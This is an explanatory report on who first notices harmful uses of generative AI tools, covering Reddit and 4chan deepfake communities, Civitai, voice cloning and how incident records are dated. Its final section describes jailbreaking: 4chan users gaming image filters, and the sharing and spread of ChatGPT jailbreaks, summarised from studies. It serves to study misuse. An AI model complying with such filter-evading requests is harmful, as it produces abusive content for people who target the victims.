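# Who discovers the harmful uses of new generative AI tools first, and where

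## What counts as discovering a harmful use, and how is it dated?

Generative AI tools are programs that produce text, images, audio, video or code on request. People have used them to cause harm since at least 2017. Harmful uses include fake pornography of real people, telephone fraud in a copied voice and propaganda from invented social media accounts. The companies and volunteers who build the tools are often not the first to know about a new harmful use. A pupil, a parent or a reporter may see it earlier, and more time can pass before the developer acts. Working out who saw it first and how much time passed requires dates, which come from a patchy public record.

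A harmful use can involve one person who misuses the tool and another who reports it, as a school case from Washington State shows. In the autumn of 2023, a boy at Issaquah High School, near Seattle, reportedly took photographs of several girls at the school, used an AI app to turn them into fake nudes and passed the results around. A parent told the television station KIRO 7. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, later filed the case as *Incident 617*. They listed the boy as the person who had used the system and its developer as "Unknown".

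### Misuse, first use, first notice and first response

Misuse is the deliberate use of a generative tool in a way that harms someone. This excludes faults, such as when a chatbot invents a court ruling and a lawyer files it in good faith. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, use a wider definition that also covers actions that only might cause harm and attacks on the AI systems themselves. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, point out that a faked video in a scam can count as misuse even if the tool worked as designed. In such cases there is no error message, so somebody has to recognise the harm.

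First use is the earliest known time someone put a tool to a given harmful use. First notice is the earliest known time someone other than the misusers recognised that use as harmful and said so. First response is the developer's or platform's earliest action that made the use harder. The notice lag runs from first use to first notice, and the response lag from first notice to first response. In Issaquah the response lag has no end date because no developer is known to have acted. Legislators passed a state law against such images of minors, but legislation does not count as a first response under this definition.

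"Earliest known" carries a good deal of weight in these definitions. A documented first use shows only that the use had begun by then; it may have begun earlier. The same goes for first notice, and the errors do not cancel. Suppose a misuse begins on 1 March, a victim complains to her school on 10 March, a newspaper reports a case of 25 March on 1 April, and the developer blocks the use on 8 April. The true notice lag is 9 days and the true response lag 29. A researcher who has only the newspaper and the developer's announcement arrives at 7 days for each, and the developer looks about four times as quick as it was. (A developer that quietly tightens a filter and tells no one will look slower than it was.)

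It also matters what "a given harmful use" covers. The boy in Issaquah may have been the first at his school to make fake nudes of girls he knew, but people elsewhere had done it before him. When a researcher shows that a model could help a swindler, the database's editors file the weakness as an "issue" until someone is harmed or nearly harmed. Some misuse has no clear beginning. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, list "temporal ambiguities" among their main difficulties and give Russian disinformation campaigns as an example, since these run for long periods, cross borders and keep changing. The date of first use for such a campaign is partly an editor's decision.

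### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether a developer could have noticed a misuse depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can store each request and result, along with the account and the time. It can search these records later, and it can also refuse requests or close accounts. The first misuse of a hosted model therefore leaves a timestamp, but only the provider can read it. Outsiders learn of it if the company publishes it, as some do in periodic threat reports.

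An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and run. The request and the resulting picture can stay on the user's own machine, so the developer has no log to search. Logs may exist if the operator of a nudify app, a service that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, runs someone else's open-weight model on its own servers. But the operator holds those logs, and its business is selling the misuse.

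The difference also affects the response. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, contrast deepfake software with self-driving cars. After one of its test cars killed someone in 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its autonomous driving. No single company operated the deepfake programs. Users had copied the code thousands of times on the code-sharing site GitHub, so no company or regulator could recall it. Often nobody knows which program was involved. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, reporters name Meta, the platforms' owner, and leave out the tool that made the scam.

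### The record

No authority systematically collects reports of harmful uses. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that as of May 2026 only the European Union, California and New York had laws requiring AI companies to report incidents, with New York's taking effect in 2027. The European rules cover serious incidents involving certain systems, while the American laws cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of developers. None of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports.

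Dates of first use and first notice therefore come from different kinds of sources. A press report has an exact publication date but is usually vague about when the events it describes happened. Forum archives record the minute of a post, but not what its writer had done before posting. Police files can show who misused the tool and when, provided someone complained. A survey can reach victims who never complained, but it rarely yields a date. Company reports draw on logs that nobody else can see, and the company chooses which cases to include.

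These sources can differ widely in scale. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) compares five public sources on harm from faked media. One of them, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for child sexual abuse imagery, assessed 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents of every kind in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). Videos and incidents are different units, but a reader who had only the incident count could not estimate the number of videos from it.

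Two databases hold most of the compiled incidents. The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in articles, court filings and social media posts, which editors then sort into incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, it held 1,460 incidents built from 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. They found that most contributors submit what they happen to read. The other database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It is automated and uses only news. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, and language models then identify which of the AI-related events are incidents (actual harm) or hazards (possible harm). The monitor is much larger, with 9,218 incidents and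 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues counted.

Neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD monitor was built to establish who discovered a harmful use first. Under the AI Incident Database's current rules, editors use the date of the harmful event, then the first harm in an ongoing episode, then the earliest event in a connected series. If none of these is known, they use the date of a lawsuit or complaint, then the first public report, and finally the publication date of the article they started from. All six kinds of date go in the same field. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event.

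The AI Incident Database dates the Issaquah case to 9 November 2023, although KIRO 7 had reported only that the pictures had been circulating "recently". The articles in the OECD monitor's entry, *AI Deepfake Apps Used to Create and Circulate Fake Nude Images*, begin on 22 April 2024, when the *New York Times* wrote about the new state laws. Using the monitor's date as the date of first notice would therefore place it more than five months late.

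### What Marchal and colleagues counted

Marchal and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and elsewhere in Google, made an early attempt to count misuse across all kinds of generative tools, covering January 2023 to March 2024. They looked for possible abuse with a "social listening" tool, which gathers text from X, Reddit, blogs and news sites, and with a separate keyword search of news sites and blogs. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant reports, 191 cases remained. Two researchers independently read each report and assigned it one or more tactics, then settled disagreements by discussion. They also noted the actor, goal and target where the report allowed.

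Nearly nine in ten cases exploited the tools' ordinary capabilities and required little technical skill. The rest were attacks on AI systems. Almost all of these were demonstrations by researchers, and only two were real-world attacks. The table shows how often the study matched a tactic to each goal.

| Goal | Matches | Share | Commonest tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaying opinion | 66 | 26.5% | Impersonating a real person |
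| Making money from content or services | 51 | 20.5% | Mass production of content |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% | Impersonating a real person |
| Research and testing | 37 | 14.9% | Slipping instructions into a model's input |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% | Sexual images of adults without consent |
| Reach for a message or brand | 9 | 3.6% | Copying protected work |
| All others, including cyberattacks (3) | 25 | 10.0% | Varied |

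Marchal and colleagues calculate the percentages by goal from 249 matches between a tactic and a goal, although they describe them as shares of reported cases. One case could produce several matches. Impersonation had the most matches overall (55), followed by mass production and amplification (34), invented online personas (31) and falsified evidence (29).

The researchers themselves question how far these shares reflect misuse rather than news coverage. They write that reporters favour the sensational, that someone who uses a model to disguise malicious code may never make the news, and that companies may keep such cases private. Three matches for cyberattacks in fifteen months are therefore weak evidence that cyberattacks were rare. The keywords were also limited to English words and product names. The coding covered who misused a tool and against whom, but not who noticed the misuse,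 so the study cannot show who noticed it first.

### What later counts add

Later counts are higher. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Booth found that reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022, and that since 2023 incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. The OECD monitor reached 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, and by early December it held about 19,500 incidents and hazards.

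It is hard to infer a trend in harm from these counts. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how often each use causes harm, how many people use the tools, and how readily others report it. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Our World in Data also warns, in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), that the totals for earlier years keep changing.

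Abraham and colleagues tested press-based counting against an official register, though for self-driving cars rather than generative tools. California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most four incidents a month, and the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.123, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The database recorded no incidents in more than half of the months, while the state received at least one report every month.

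No such register exists for deepfakes. For the 296 deepfake incidents in the database up to September 2025, Abraham and colleagues found that the lag between event and report was several years in many cases before 2019 but had a median of one day after 2021. They take this as a sign that the database now captures public concern almost as it arises. But if an editor cannot date an event and enters the date of the first report instead, the lag is automatically zero. The mean of 17 days suggests that some cases came to light much later, and the lag cannot be measured for misuse that nobody has reported yet.

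### Biases of the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a funnel. Someone must detect the harm and recognise AI's part in it. A record has to survive and reach a person willing to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. If half the cases got through each of these six stages, one in 64 would reach the end. Some groups' cases get through far more easily than others, which distorts the picture of who came first.

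Public venues are easier to search than private ones. Marchal and colleagues' cases include users of the anonymous message board 4chan who cloned celebrities' voices for abuse. Anyone could read the posts, and the company behind the voice tool tightened its rules. If a swindler had tried to defraud a pensioner by telephone with the same tool a week earlier, a search would have found no trace of the call, and the 4chan users would be recorded as the first to abuse the tool.

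English-language reports count for too much in dating discoveries. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, lists among its limitations that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI actors. News coverage had this slant long before AI. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites earlier work which found that a disaster in Africa needs a death toll 40 times that of one in Eastern Europe to get equal coverage in American media. Some contributors to the AI Incident Database use machine translation to find foreign cases, which helps a little. But if a radio station in Brazil warns its listeners about a new voice-cloning trick in March, and an American newspaper describes the same trick in June, a search in English will credit the newspaper with the discovery and date it three months late.

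Targets often stay silent, or speak only to people who keep no record. All 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none contains a child's own account. Pupils targeted with fake nudes frequently tell no adult. In Issaquah, the parent looks like the first person to notice because he or she spoke to a television station, but the girls in the pictures, or friends who saw them on a phone, may well have known earlier. Firms that lose money to a faked voice have their own reasons to keep quiet, and when they do, the first victim to go public is taken to be the first one harmed.

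Security vendors gain from alarm about the threats they sell protection against. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), an academic survey, cites as its first reference a press release about a tenfold surge in deepfake incidents from 2022 to 2023. The release came from Sumsub, which sells identity checks. The figure may be sound, but once a survey cites it, a vendor's claim looks like a scholarly finding. Vendor announcements can also distort the dating of a harmful use. A bank's clerks may puzzle over faked identity photographs for months before the bank's supplier issues a press release, and the supplier is then recorded as the discoverer. Organisations other than vendors also publicise alarming claims. Abraham and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post early in 2026 that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian*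 ran a story on deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a study.

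## What did hobbyist forums and anonymous boards find?

Online forums hold some of the earliest dated evidence of misuse, because posts are timestamped and members talk openly about what they are making. Between 2017 and 2024, Reddit and 4chan users were several times the first people known to put a new tool to a harmful use. They seldom called it harmful themselves. Usually a reporter did, or members of the public who came across the results elsewhere.

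### Face-swapped pornography on Reddit

In late 2017, a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. His username soon became the name for all such fakes. Demand for fake celebrity pornography existed before this software. According to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), he posted the videos to r/CelebFakes, a Reddit forum where members had for years shared photographs edited by hand to put celebrities' faces on porn performers.

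The date of first use is uncertain. Timothy Anderson, of Stanford's electrical engineering department, dates the forum r/deepfakes to 2 November 2017, so the user it was named after had presumably posted by then. But Vice reports that fans set up the forum only in the weeks after reporters found him in December.

The discovery began in 2017, when someone who had seen a clip on Reddit sent it privately to a journalist then at Vice, as he recalls in 404 Media's *Subtlefakes*. The clip showed a woman with the face of the actress Gal Gadot. It is unknown whether the sender was alarmed or merely amazed, so the first clear warning is the article that followed. Samantha Cole (2017), in *Use of accessible, open-source AI to create fake pornography raises concerns*, described the videos on 11 December for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, and warned that convincing fakes of anyone would soon be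 trivially easy to make.

The forum kept growing after the article appeared. Cole later recalled in Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies* that by mid-January 2018 forum members had produced FakeApp, a desktop program that let others make the videos without programming. A short clip still took eight to twelve hours to process. Vice's *The Toxic Online Culture of AI Assisted Porn* reports that users moved on from film stars to private people, including girls they had known in high school.

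Platforms acted only after the press had asked about the videos. On 26 January, the chat service Discord closed a group that was sharing them, reportedly after Business Insider contacted it (Sophos News, 2018). Twitter, Pornhub and the image host Gfycat announced bans over the following days. On 7 February, Reddit closed r/deepfakes, which had nearly 90,000 subscribers, under a new rule. It also used the rule to close r/CelebFakes, which it had tolerated for years. Makers of the videos had already begun to regroup on new Discord channels and their own websites.

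The code remained available after the forum was gone. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, describe how GitHub kept hosting a face-swap project, although it quickly removed some other deepfake software after users reported it.

### Stable Diffusion's early communities

Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. Stability AI published the model's files on 22 August 2022, while OpenAI was keeping its own image generator, DALL-E 2, on its own computers. The files had reportedly leaked on 4chan before the release, and users there had apparently already made sexual deepfakes of celebrities with them, according to the AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*. The database's editors dated the incident to 17 August, based on a single news article.

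OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022) is dated 24 August, only two days after Stable Diffusion's release. By then, Reddit had already banned several subreddits for sharing such images. Unlike in 2017, Reddit already had a rule against them.

Stability AI ran a beta test, attached a licence that restricted use and supplied a filter for sexual images, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). But a licence is hard to enforce on strangers' computers, and users could switch the filter off. The company also did not report testing whether people could make sexual deepfakes with the model. Most early targets were celebrities. Over the following months, enthusiasts adapted the model to depict particular people and built simpler interfaces, and anyone with a few photographs online became a possible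 target.

In November 2022 Stability AI released a second version of Stable Diffusion, trained on images from which it had filtered adult content. Users complained that it was useless for pornography and poor at depicting celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues compared the versions on Civitai, a website where people share image models. They found 37,075 models tagged as sexual that derived from the first version and 186 that derived from the second. They found 19,015 for a later model, SDXL, which the company appears to have trained on sexual images again.

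The filtering probably had less effect than these figures suggest. Kamachee and colleagues give the ratio of sexual to non-sexual derivatives as 0.49 for the first version and 0.20 for the second. The first therefore had around 75,000 non-sexual derivatives and the second fewer than 1,000. People largely ignored the second version for every purpose, perhaps partly because of the filtering. They could do so because they still had the first version on their computers.

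### Civitai

Civitai opened in November 2022, and its first model tagged "celebrity" appeared the same month. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models with that tag up to December 2024, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Most were small add-ons that steer a general image model towards one person's likeness. The researchers did not generate any images, so they judged each model's purpose by its name, tags and description. Of the 2,083 deepfake models they studied more closely on Civitai and a similar site, Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. One of the women tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

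A small group uploaded a large share of the celebrity models. The models came from 2,804 accounts. One account had uploaded 975 of them, and about half had uploaded only one each. The makers earned little on the site, where tips for all the models together came to roughly $1,500.

Civitai's rules prohibited suggestive pictures of real people. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the rule covered the pictures on display, not what a model could produce after download. A maker could therefore use a respectable portrait to advertise a model capable of producing suggestive ones. In August 2023, 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* described sexual images of real people made with the site's models. Its reporters had seen some of these images on Civitai and its Discord server. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. Kamachee and colleagues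 attribute the ban to new regulations and pressure from payment companies.

Operators of hosted services could also overlook misuse on their own pages. Bellingcat's *AnyDream* (2023) reports on an image service whose users shared their results in the company's Discord server and on its website's popular content page. These included sexual deepfakes of a user's former girlfriend and pictures generated in the name and likeness of a Canadian schoolteacher. Outside investigators, rather than the company, drew attention to the images on its site.

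After Civitai's ban, users collected more than 5,000 of the removed models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite takedown requests. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) looked for effects of the ban on 4chan, using 282,154 posts from a long-running series of threads on sexual deepfakes, dated between 9 June and 21 November 2025. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August, and the researchers suggest that users had moved to 4chan from Civitai. However, their data begin after the ban, so there is no earlier level for comparison, and the rise came two months after the ban, so it may have had other causes.

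The same study also examined how the skill spreads. Medeiros and colleagues labelled 400 posts by purpose, half of them from Reddit, and trained software to label the rest of the 4chan posts. About 1.3% of posts gave instruction or shared tools. Among the few users who posted under a name, 71 took part in other ways before they started making images, and 40 of those had already exchanged posts with someone who taught. This suggests that contact with teachers helps people start, but keen beginners may simply be more likely to ask for help, and more than 95% of the posts were anonymous.

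Most people who asked for an image or a tool apparently got nothing. Of 26,523 requests, 983 drew a reply that supplied something. The true number is probably higher, because the count relies on the least accurate part of the software, which tended to miss labels. The researchers found 54 commercial nudify apps discussed on Reddit, often in posts that advertised them. The enthusiasts on 4chan thought less of these apps, and 30% of their reactions to links to the apps were negative.

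### Cloned voices and the Taylor Swift images

In January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs opened a test version of a service that could imitate a voice from a short recording. Within days 4chan users had posted clips in which cloned celebrity voices spoke racist and violent lines. In one, a copy of Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*. Motherboard reported on the clips on 30 January. ElevenLabs acknowledged the same day that misuse was increasing, and it soon restricted cloning to paying customers. The company said it could trace any clip to the account that had made it. It may therefore have noticed the abuse before the reporters did, but no one could confirm this without its logs.

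A year later, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post got more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours. Many of her fans reported the images and flooded the site with harmless pictures of her. Reporters traced the fakes to a Telegram group whose members used commercial generators, including Microsoft's Designer. The research company Graphika traced them further back, to 4chan, where users had made a game of getting past the generators' filters and had posted pictures of Swift more than a week before these reached X. X temporarily blocked searches for her name, and Microsoft tightened Designer's filters.

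The boards' users clearly knew that the makers of these generators forbade such pictures, because the point of the game was to break that rule. Nobody objected until the images reached people who cared about the woman in them. If the pictures had stayed on 4chan, the first use might never have come to light.

| Case | Venue of first known use | Notice lag | Response lag | First to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
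| Face-swapped videos, 2017 | Reddit | About 39 days | 46 days | Discord |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | 4chan | About a week | Under a day | Reddit |
| Models of real people, 2022 | Civitai | About 9 months | About 21 months | Civitai |
| Cloned voices, 2023 | 4chan | Days | About a day | ElevenLabs |
| Taylor Swift images, 2024 | 4chan | Over a week | A few days | X and Microsoft |

The dates behind the table are not equally reliable. The 39-day lag runs from the date Anderson gives for the Reddit forum to Cole's article, and Vice must have received the tip sooner. For Civitai, the lags run from the first celebrity model to the 404 Media investigation and then to the ban on models of real people. Someone may have complained to the site long before the investigation.

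ElevenLabs and Microsoft, the developers that responded within days, both ran hosted models and could change what every user could do, while Stability AI had no such control over files it had already given away. But the voice clips and the Swift images were also embarrassing news about very famous people, so it is hard to separate the effect of hosting from that of publicity. The Canadian schoolteacher's pictures were also on a hosted service.

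### Political images on /pol/

Users of 4chan's politics board, /pol/, run threads for what they call "memetic warfare", in which they trade propaganda images and advice on generating them. In *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025) collected 900 images from April to July 2024 and ran them through software that estimates whether a picture is AI-generated. They kept the images that scored above 0.85 out of 1, which left 66 unique ones. Of these, 46 showed recognisable figures. Nineteen had racist content and 19 had antisemitic content, with some counted in both groups, and six used Nazi imagery. One imitated a children's film poster to mock Jewish families.

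Of the 900 images described as coming from 4chan, more than 800 came from a Twitter account that reposts material from the board, and only about 100 came directly from the threads. This weakens the sample, because whoever ran the account had already chosen which images to repost. The 66 images therefore cannot show how much of the board's output is AI-generated. They also cannot date the first such use, because the threads were well established by April 2024. The study does document that users shared guides along with the pictures. It found similar images in the threads and on the Twitter account, so the material was reaching people who never visited 4chan.

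### Search hits for video models

By 2025 open-weight models could produce realistic video, and Kamachee and colleagues asked which of them people were using for sexual content. They listed the ten families of general video models with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They then checked more than 50 websites, chat servers and other venues to see where they could count results, and chose six subreddits, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models.

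The researchers searched Reddit for each family's name in three general forums about AI images and video and three sexual ones, and counted the results. On Civitai and the archive, they searched with the filter for sexual content on and then off, and took the difference as the number of sexual models. They counted Civitai's videos separately, using three search terms for nudity. They converted each count to a share of the total for the ten families, then divided each family's share of sexual results by its share of other results. A ratio above 1 means the family is more prominent in sexual content than elsewhere.

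| Model family | Sexual subreddits: share (ratio) | Sexual models on Civitai and archive: share (ratio) | Sexual videos on Civitai: share (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40.1% (2.54) | 62.0% (1.50) | 94.1% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 45.5% (1.90) | 7.8% (0.89) | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% (0.70) | 15.9% (0.67) | 4.9% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (0.04) | 5.9% (2.33) | 1.0% (0.17) |

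These four families account for more than 90% of the sexual results in every venue, which supports the claim that a few models dominate. Kamachee and colleagues also name all four as disproportionately used for sexual content, but the ratios consistently support this only for Wan. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each score below 1 on two of the three measures, and LTX-Video's ratio is 0.04 on Reddit but 2.33 on Civitai.

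Search hits are also weak evidence that anyone was harmed. The counts cover sexual content in general, most of which may not show real people, and Kamachee and colleagues say they assume it is a fair proxy for sexual deepfakes. People may name a model in a post to praise it, complain about it or ask how to install it. Because "Stable Video Diffusion" is made up of words common in this field, a search for it may return posts about the image generator Stable Diffusion. The shares also don't measure total volume or cover venues that cannot be searched. In the 4chan threads that Medeiros and colleagues studied, some long-standing members said they kept more extreme images for private messaging groups.

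The researchers also ran the Reddit searches for one hosted model, Grok Imagine from Elon Musk's company xAI. In November 2025 its ratio was 0.58, well below those of Wan and Stable Video Diffusion. In late December, users began using Grok's image editing on a huge scale to undress women in photographs on X. The low ratio was not exactly wrong, since the searches concerned video and the abuse involved still pictures, but anyone relying on it would have had no warning of the abuse.

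### Models built for harmful services

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, September 2026) widened the count from one site to eight. Wang, Xu and Lin looked for image models whose makers openly advertise them for purposes that the sites prohibit or restrict. They read the rules of seven model-sharing sites and sorted those purposes into ten categories, from sexual content to medical misinformation. The eighth site, an archive, has no published rules. They then searched all eight sites with 99 keywords, which produced 42,906 candidates, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 read each description to decide whether the model generated images from text and what it was for. That left 23,947 models, dated from October 2022 to May 2026.

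About three-quarters of the models Wang and colleagues found were for sexual content, and 38% were for copying protected characters or brands. A model could fall into several categories. Only 935, or 4%, were for the likeness of a real person, far fewer than the 34,439 celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had found on Civitai alone. Civitai had banned such models in the meantime, but the two studies also used different methods. Hawkins and colleagues collected everything under one tag, while Wang and colleagues searched with ten keywords per category and kept only models with an explicit advertisement.

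The total of nearly 24,000 also needs careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues pooled the rules of all the sites, so a model can count as harmful because one site prohibits what another permits. They also counted each version of a model, and each copy on another site, separately. Much of the sexual material involves no real person.

They found that around 41% of the models had copies on other sites, often because the sites mirror one another. About 12% remained available through the archive after their original site banned them. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its policy, many models appeared in the archive at once. Experienced users evidently knew where else to look, but a ban by one site can still put off casual users, who may not.

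Some of the makers had also turned professional by 2026. One service that built models to order had completed 914 commissions and was advertised through a group of 668 models across three sites.

### Were the hobbyists lead users?

Eric von Hippel, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the term "lead users" in 1986. Lead users have a need months or years before most of the market does, and they expect to gain a great deal from meeting it. No manufacturer yet sells what they want, so many of them build it or adapt an existing product. Von Hippel had earlier found that scientists, not instrument makers, had invented many important scientific instruments. Later research found a similar pattern among the cyclists who built the first mountain bikes.

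He gave two reasons why users can be ahead of manufacturers. Knowledge of a need is "sticky", meaning that it is hard to pass on. For example, a cyclist knows from riding what breaks on a steep descent, but a bicycle company would have to find out. Users also often give their designs away, since they lose little and gain reputation and other people's improvements. A company that finds its lead users can therefore see where demand is going. If the idea holds for misuse, a developer could watch the right forums and learn of harmful uses before they spread.

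The Reddit case fits von Hippel's account well. Members of r/CelebFakes had wanted convincing fakes for years and had made do with photo editing. One member adapted free software to make them and shared his technique. Another turned it into a program that others could use, and the forum then grew quickly. The same pattern appeared on a larger scale on Civitai, where a core of prolific makers shared their models for very little money. Commercial suppliers followed, as von Hippel would expect, and by 2023 pupils with no technical knowledge were using nudify apps on their classmates.

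The voice clips and the Swift images fit this pattern less well. The 4chan users used a cloning service as its maker had designed it, or tried different wordings until a filter failed, rather than adapting a product. They also had no clear need ahead of everybody else, except perhaps the wish to shock. 4chan contributed a large number of people willing to try anything on the day a tool appeared. Marchal and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten cases of misuse required little technical skill, which suggests that this sort of discovery is common and that a search for gifted tinkerers would miss it.

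Von Hippel's theory is also about people who experience the results of their own inventions. A cyclist who makes his own brakes may fall if they fail, and he can use that experience to improve the next design. A sexual deepfake benefits its maker but harms a woman who may not know the forum exists. A developer that studied r/deepfakes in December 2017 would have learned what its members wanted next, such as faster processing and an easier program, but little about the harm, because the people who suffered it were not members.

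Lead users are also easier to identify in hindsight, once the market has followed them. At the time, their posts sit among thousands of others that come to nothing, like the unanswered requests on 4chan. Anyone who misused a tool earlier but in private does not appear on the forums.

### Harmless hobbyists and early warnings

Most people who experimented with these tools had nothing to do with abuse. When Reddit closed r/deepfakes, it left open r/SFWdeepfakes, where members swapped faces in non-pornographic clips. A week after Stable Diffusion's release, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) explained in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* how readers could run it at home. In October 2023, Willison pointed to a Discord server where 500,000 members exchanged tips on cloning singers' voices for cover versions, though some of the singers may have objected. Hobbyists and abusers used the same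 techniques, so a developer could not have told them apart by their software.

Members of r/deepfakes said their work was harmless. Dazed's *The Crackdown on AI Assisted Fake Porn Is Starting* quotes a post by one member who denied any malicious intent and wrote, "We are painting with revolutionary, experimental technology." Other members were already looking for new sites to host the videos.

Warnings came from individuals at the edge of these communities. Someone who had seen the Gadot clip on Reddit wrote to a journalist, and GitHub users reported deepfake software to the site. Years later, a Reddit user commented under a series of sexual videos generated from an ordinary photograph that this would have wild implications for anyone who shares pictures of themselves online. Kamachee and colleagues quote the comment, which may otherwise have reached only the people watching the videos. Reporting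 a post to a forum's own moderators could backfire. In November 2025 a 4chan user complained that the moderators had left a well-known maker of sexual deepfakes alone and were banning the people who reported him.

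## What do jailbreak communities reveal, and how quickly does it spread?

The 4chan users who got sexual pictures of Taylor Swift out of commercial image generators were jailbreaking them, which means writing requests that make a model produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Jailbreaking chatbots became a popular pastime as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. People posted their successes on Twitter, Reddit and Discord for anyone to copy. A developer that read these posts could learn within hours that a safeguard had failed, but the posts seldom showed whether anyone had been harmed.

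### The first enthusiasts

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 who regularly got language models to misbehave. They started with the most active people in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, students, an artist and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to take part.

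Most of the jailbreakers interviewed did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One man described spending an hour or two on something he hadn't meant to try. Some played games with a fixed goal, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead. Many were worried about the technology, and one wanted the public to see that OpenAI did not have its models under control. A few hoped the hobby would lead to a job. Others enjoyed the attention, and one interviewee's tweet reached 100,000 people.

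None of the 28 interviewees expressed a wish to do harm. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to admit to crimes in an interview. They also studied only people who shared their jailbreaks openly, which excludes anyone who found one and quietly used it. The interviews therefore explain why the most visible people took part, but they can't show how many others had worse intentions.

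One interviewee estimated that the core of the community was a dozen active people on Twitter, who traded ideas in group chats. Some of them kept public collections of examples, which were also used by developers, who urgently needed people to test their models. One interviewee who tested models professionally said the team had ended up doing what Twitter users had been doing for six months.

In April 2023, Fortune (2023) described a growing jailbreak community of anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors. One member, Alex Albert, ran a newsletter with several thousand followers and a website, JailbreakChat, where visitors could submit jailbreaks and vote on whether they worked. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), new entries went through only a brief check.

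### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues tracked the spread of jailbreaks during ChatGPT's first year. They collected 15,140 prompts (written instructions to a model) dating from December 2022 to December 2023 from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 were jailbreaks.

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only once. Another 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific, a Discord user, shared 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

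Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs do most of the sharing. That is plausible, although one person may have opened several of the 803 accounts they counted. The count also leaves out everyone who copied a jailbreak without posting one. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members at the time, but the researchers collected jailbreaks from only 183 accounts there.

To see how jailbreaks moved between venues, Shen and colleagues sorted those with similar wording into 131 groups of texts, which they call "communities". About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine jailbreaks. On average, these small groups involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The researchers suggest that users pass on and adapt the jailbreaks that work, while the others soon disappear.

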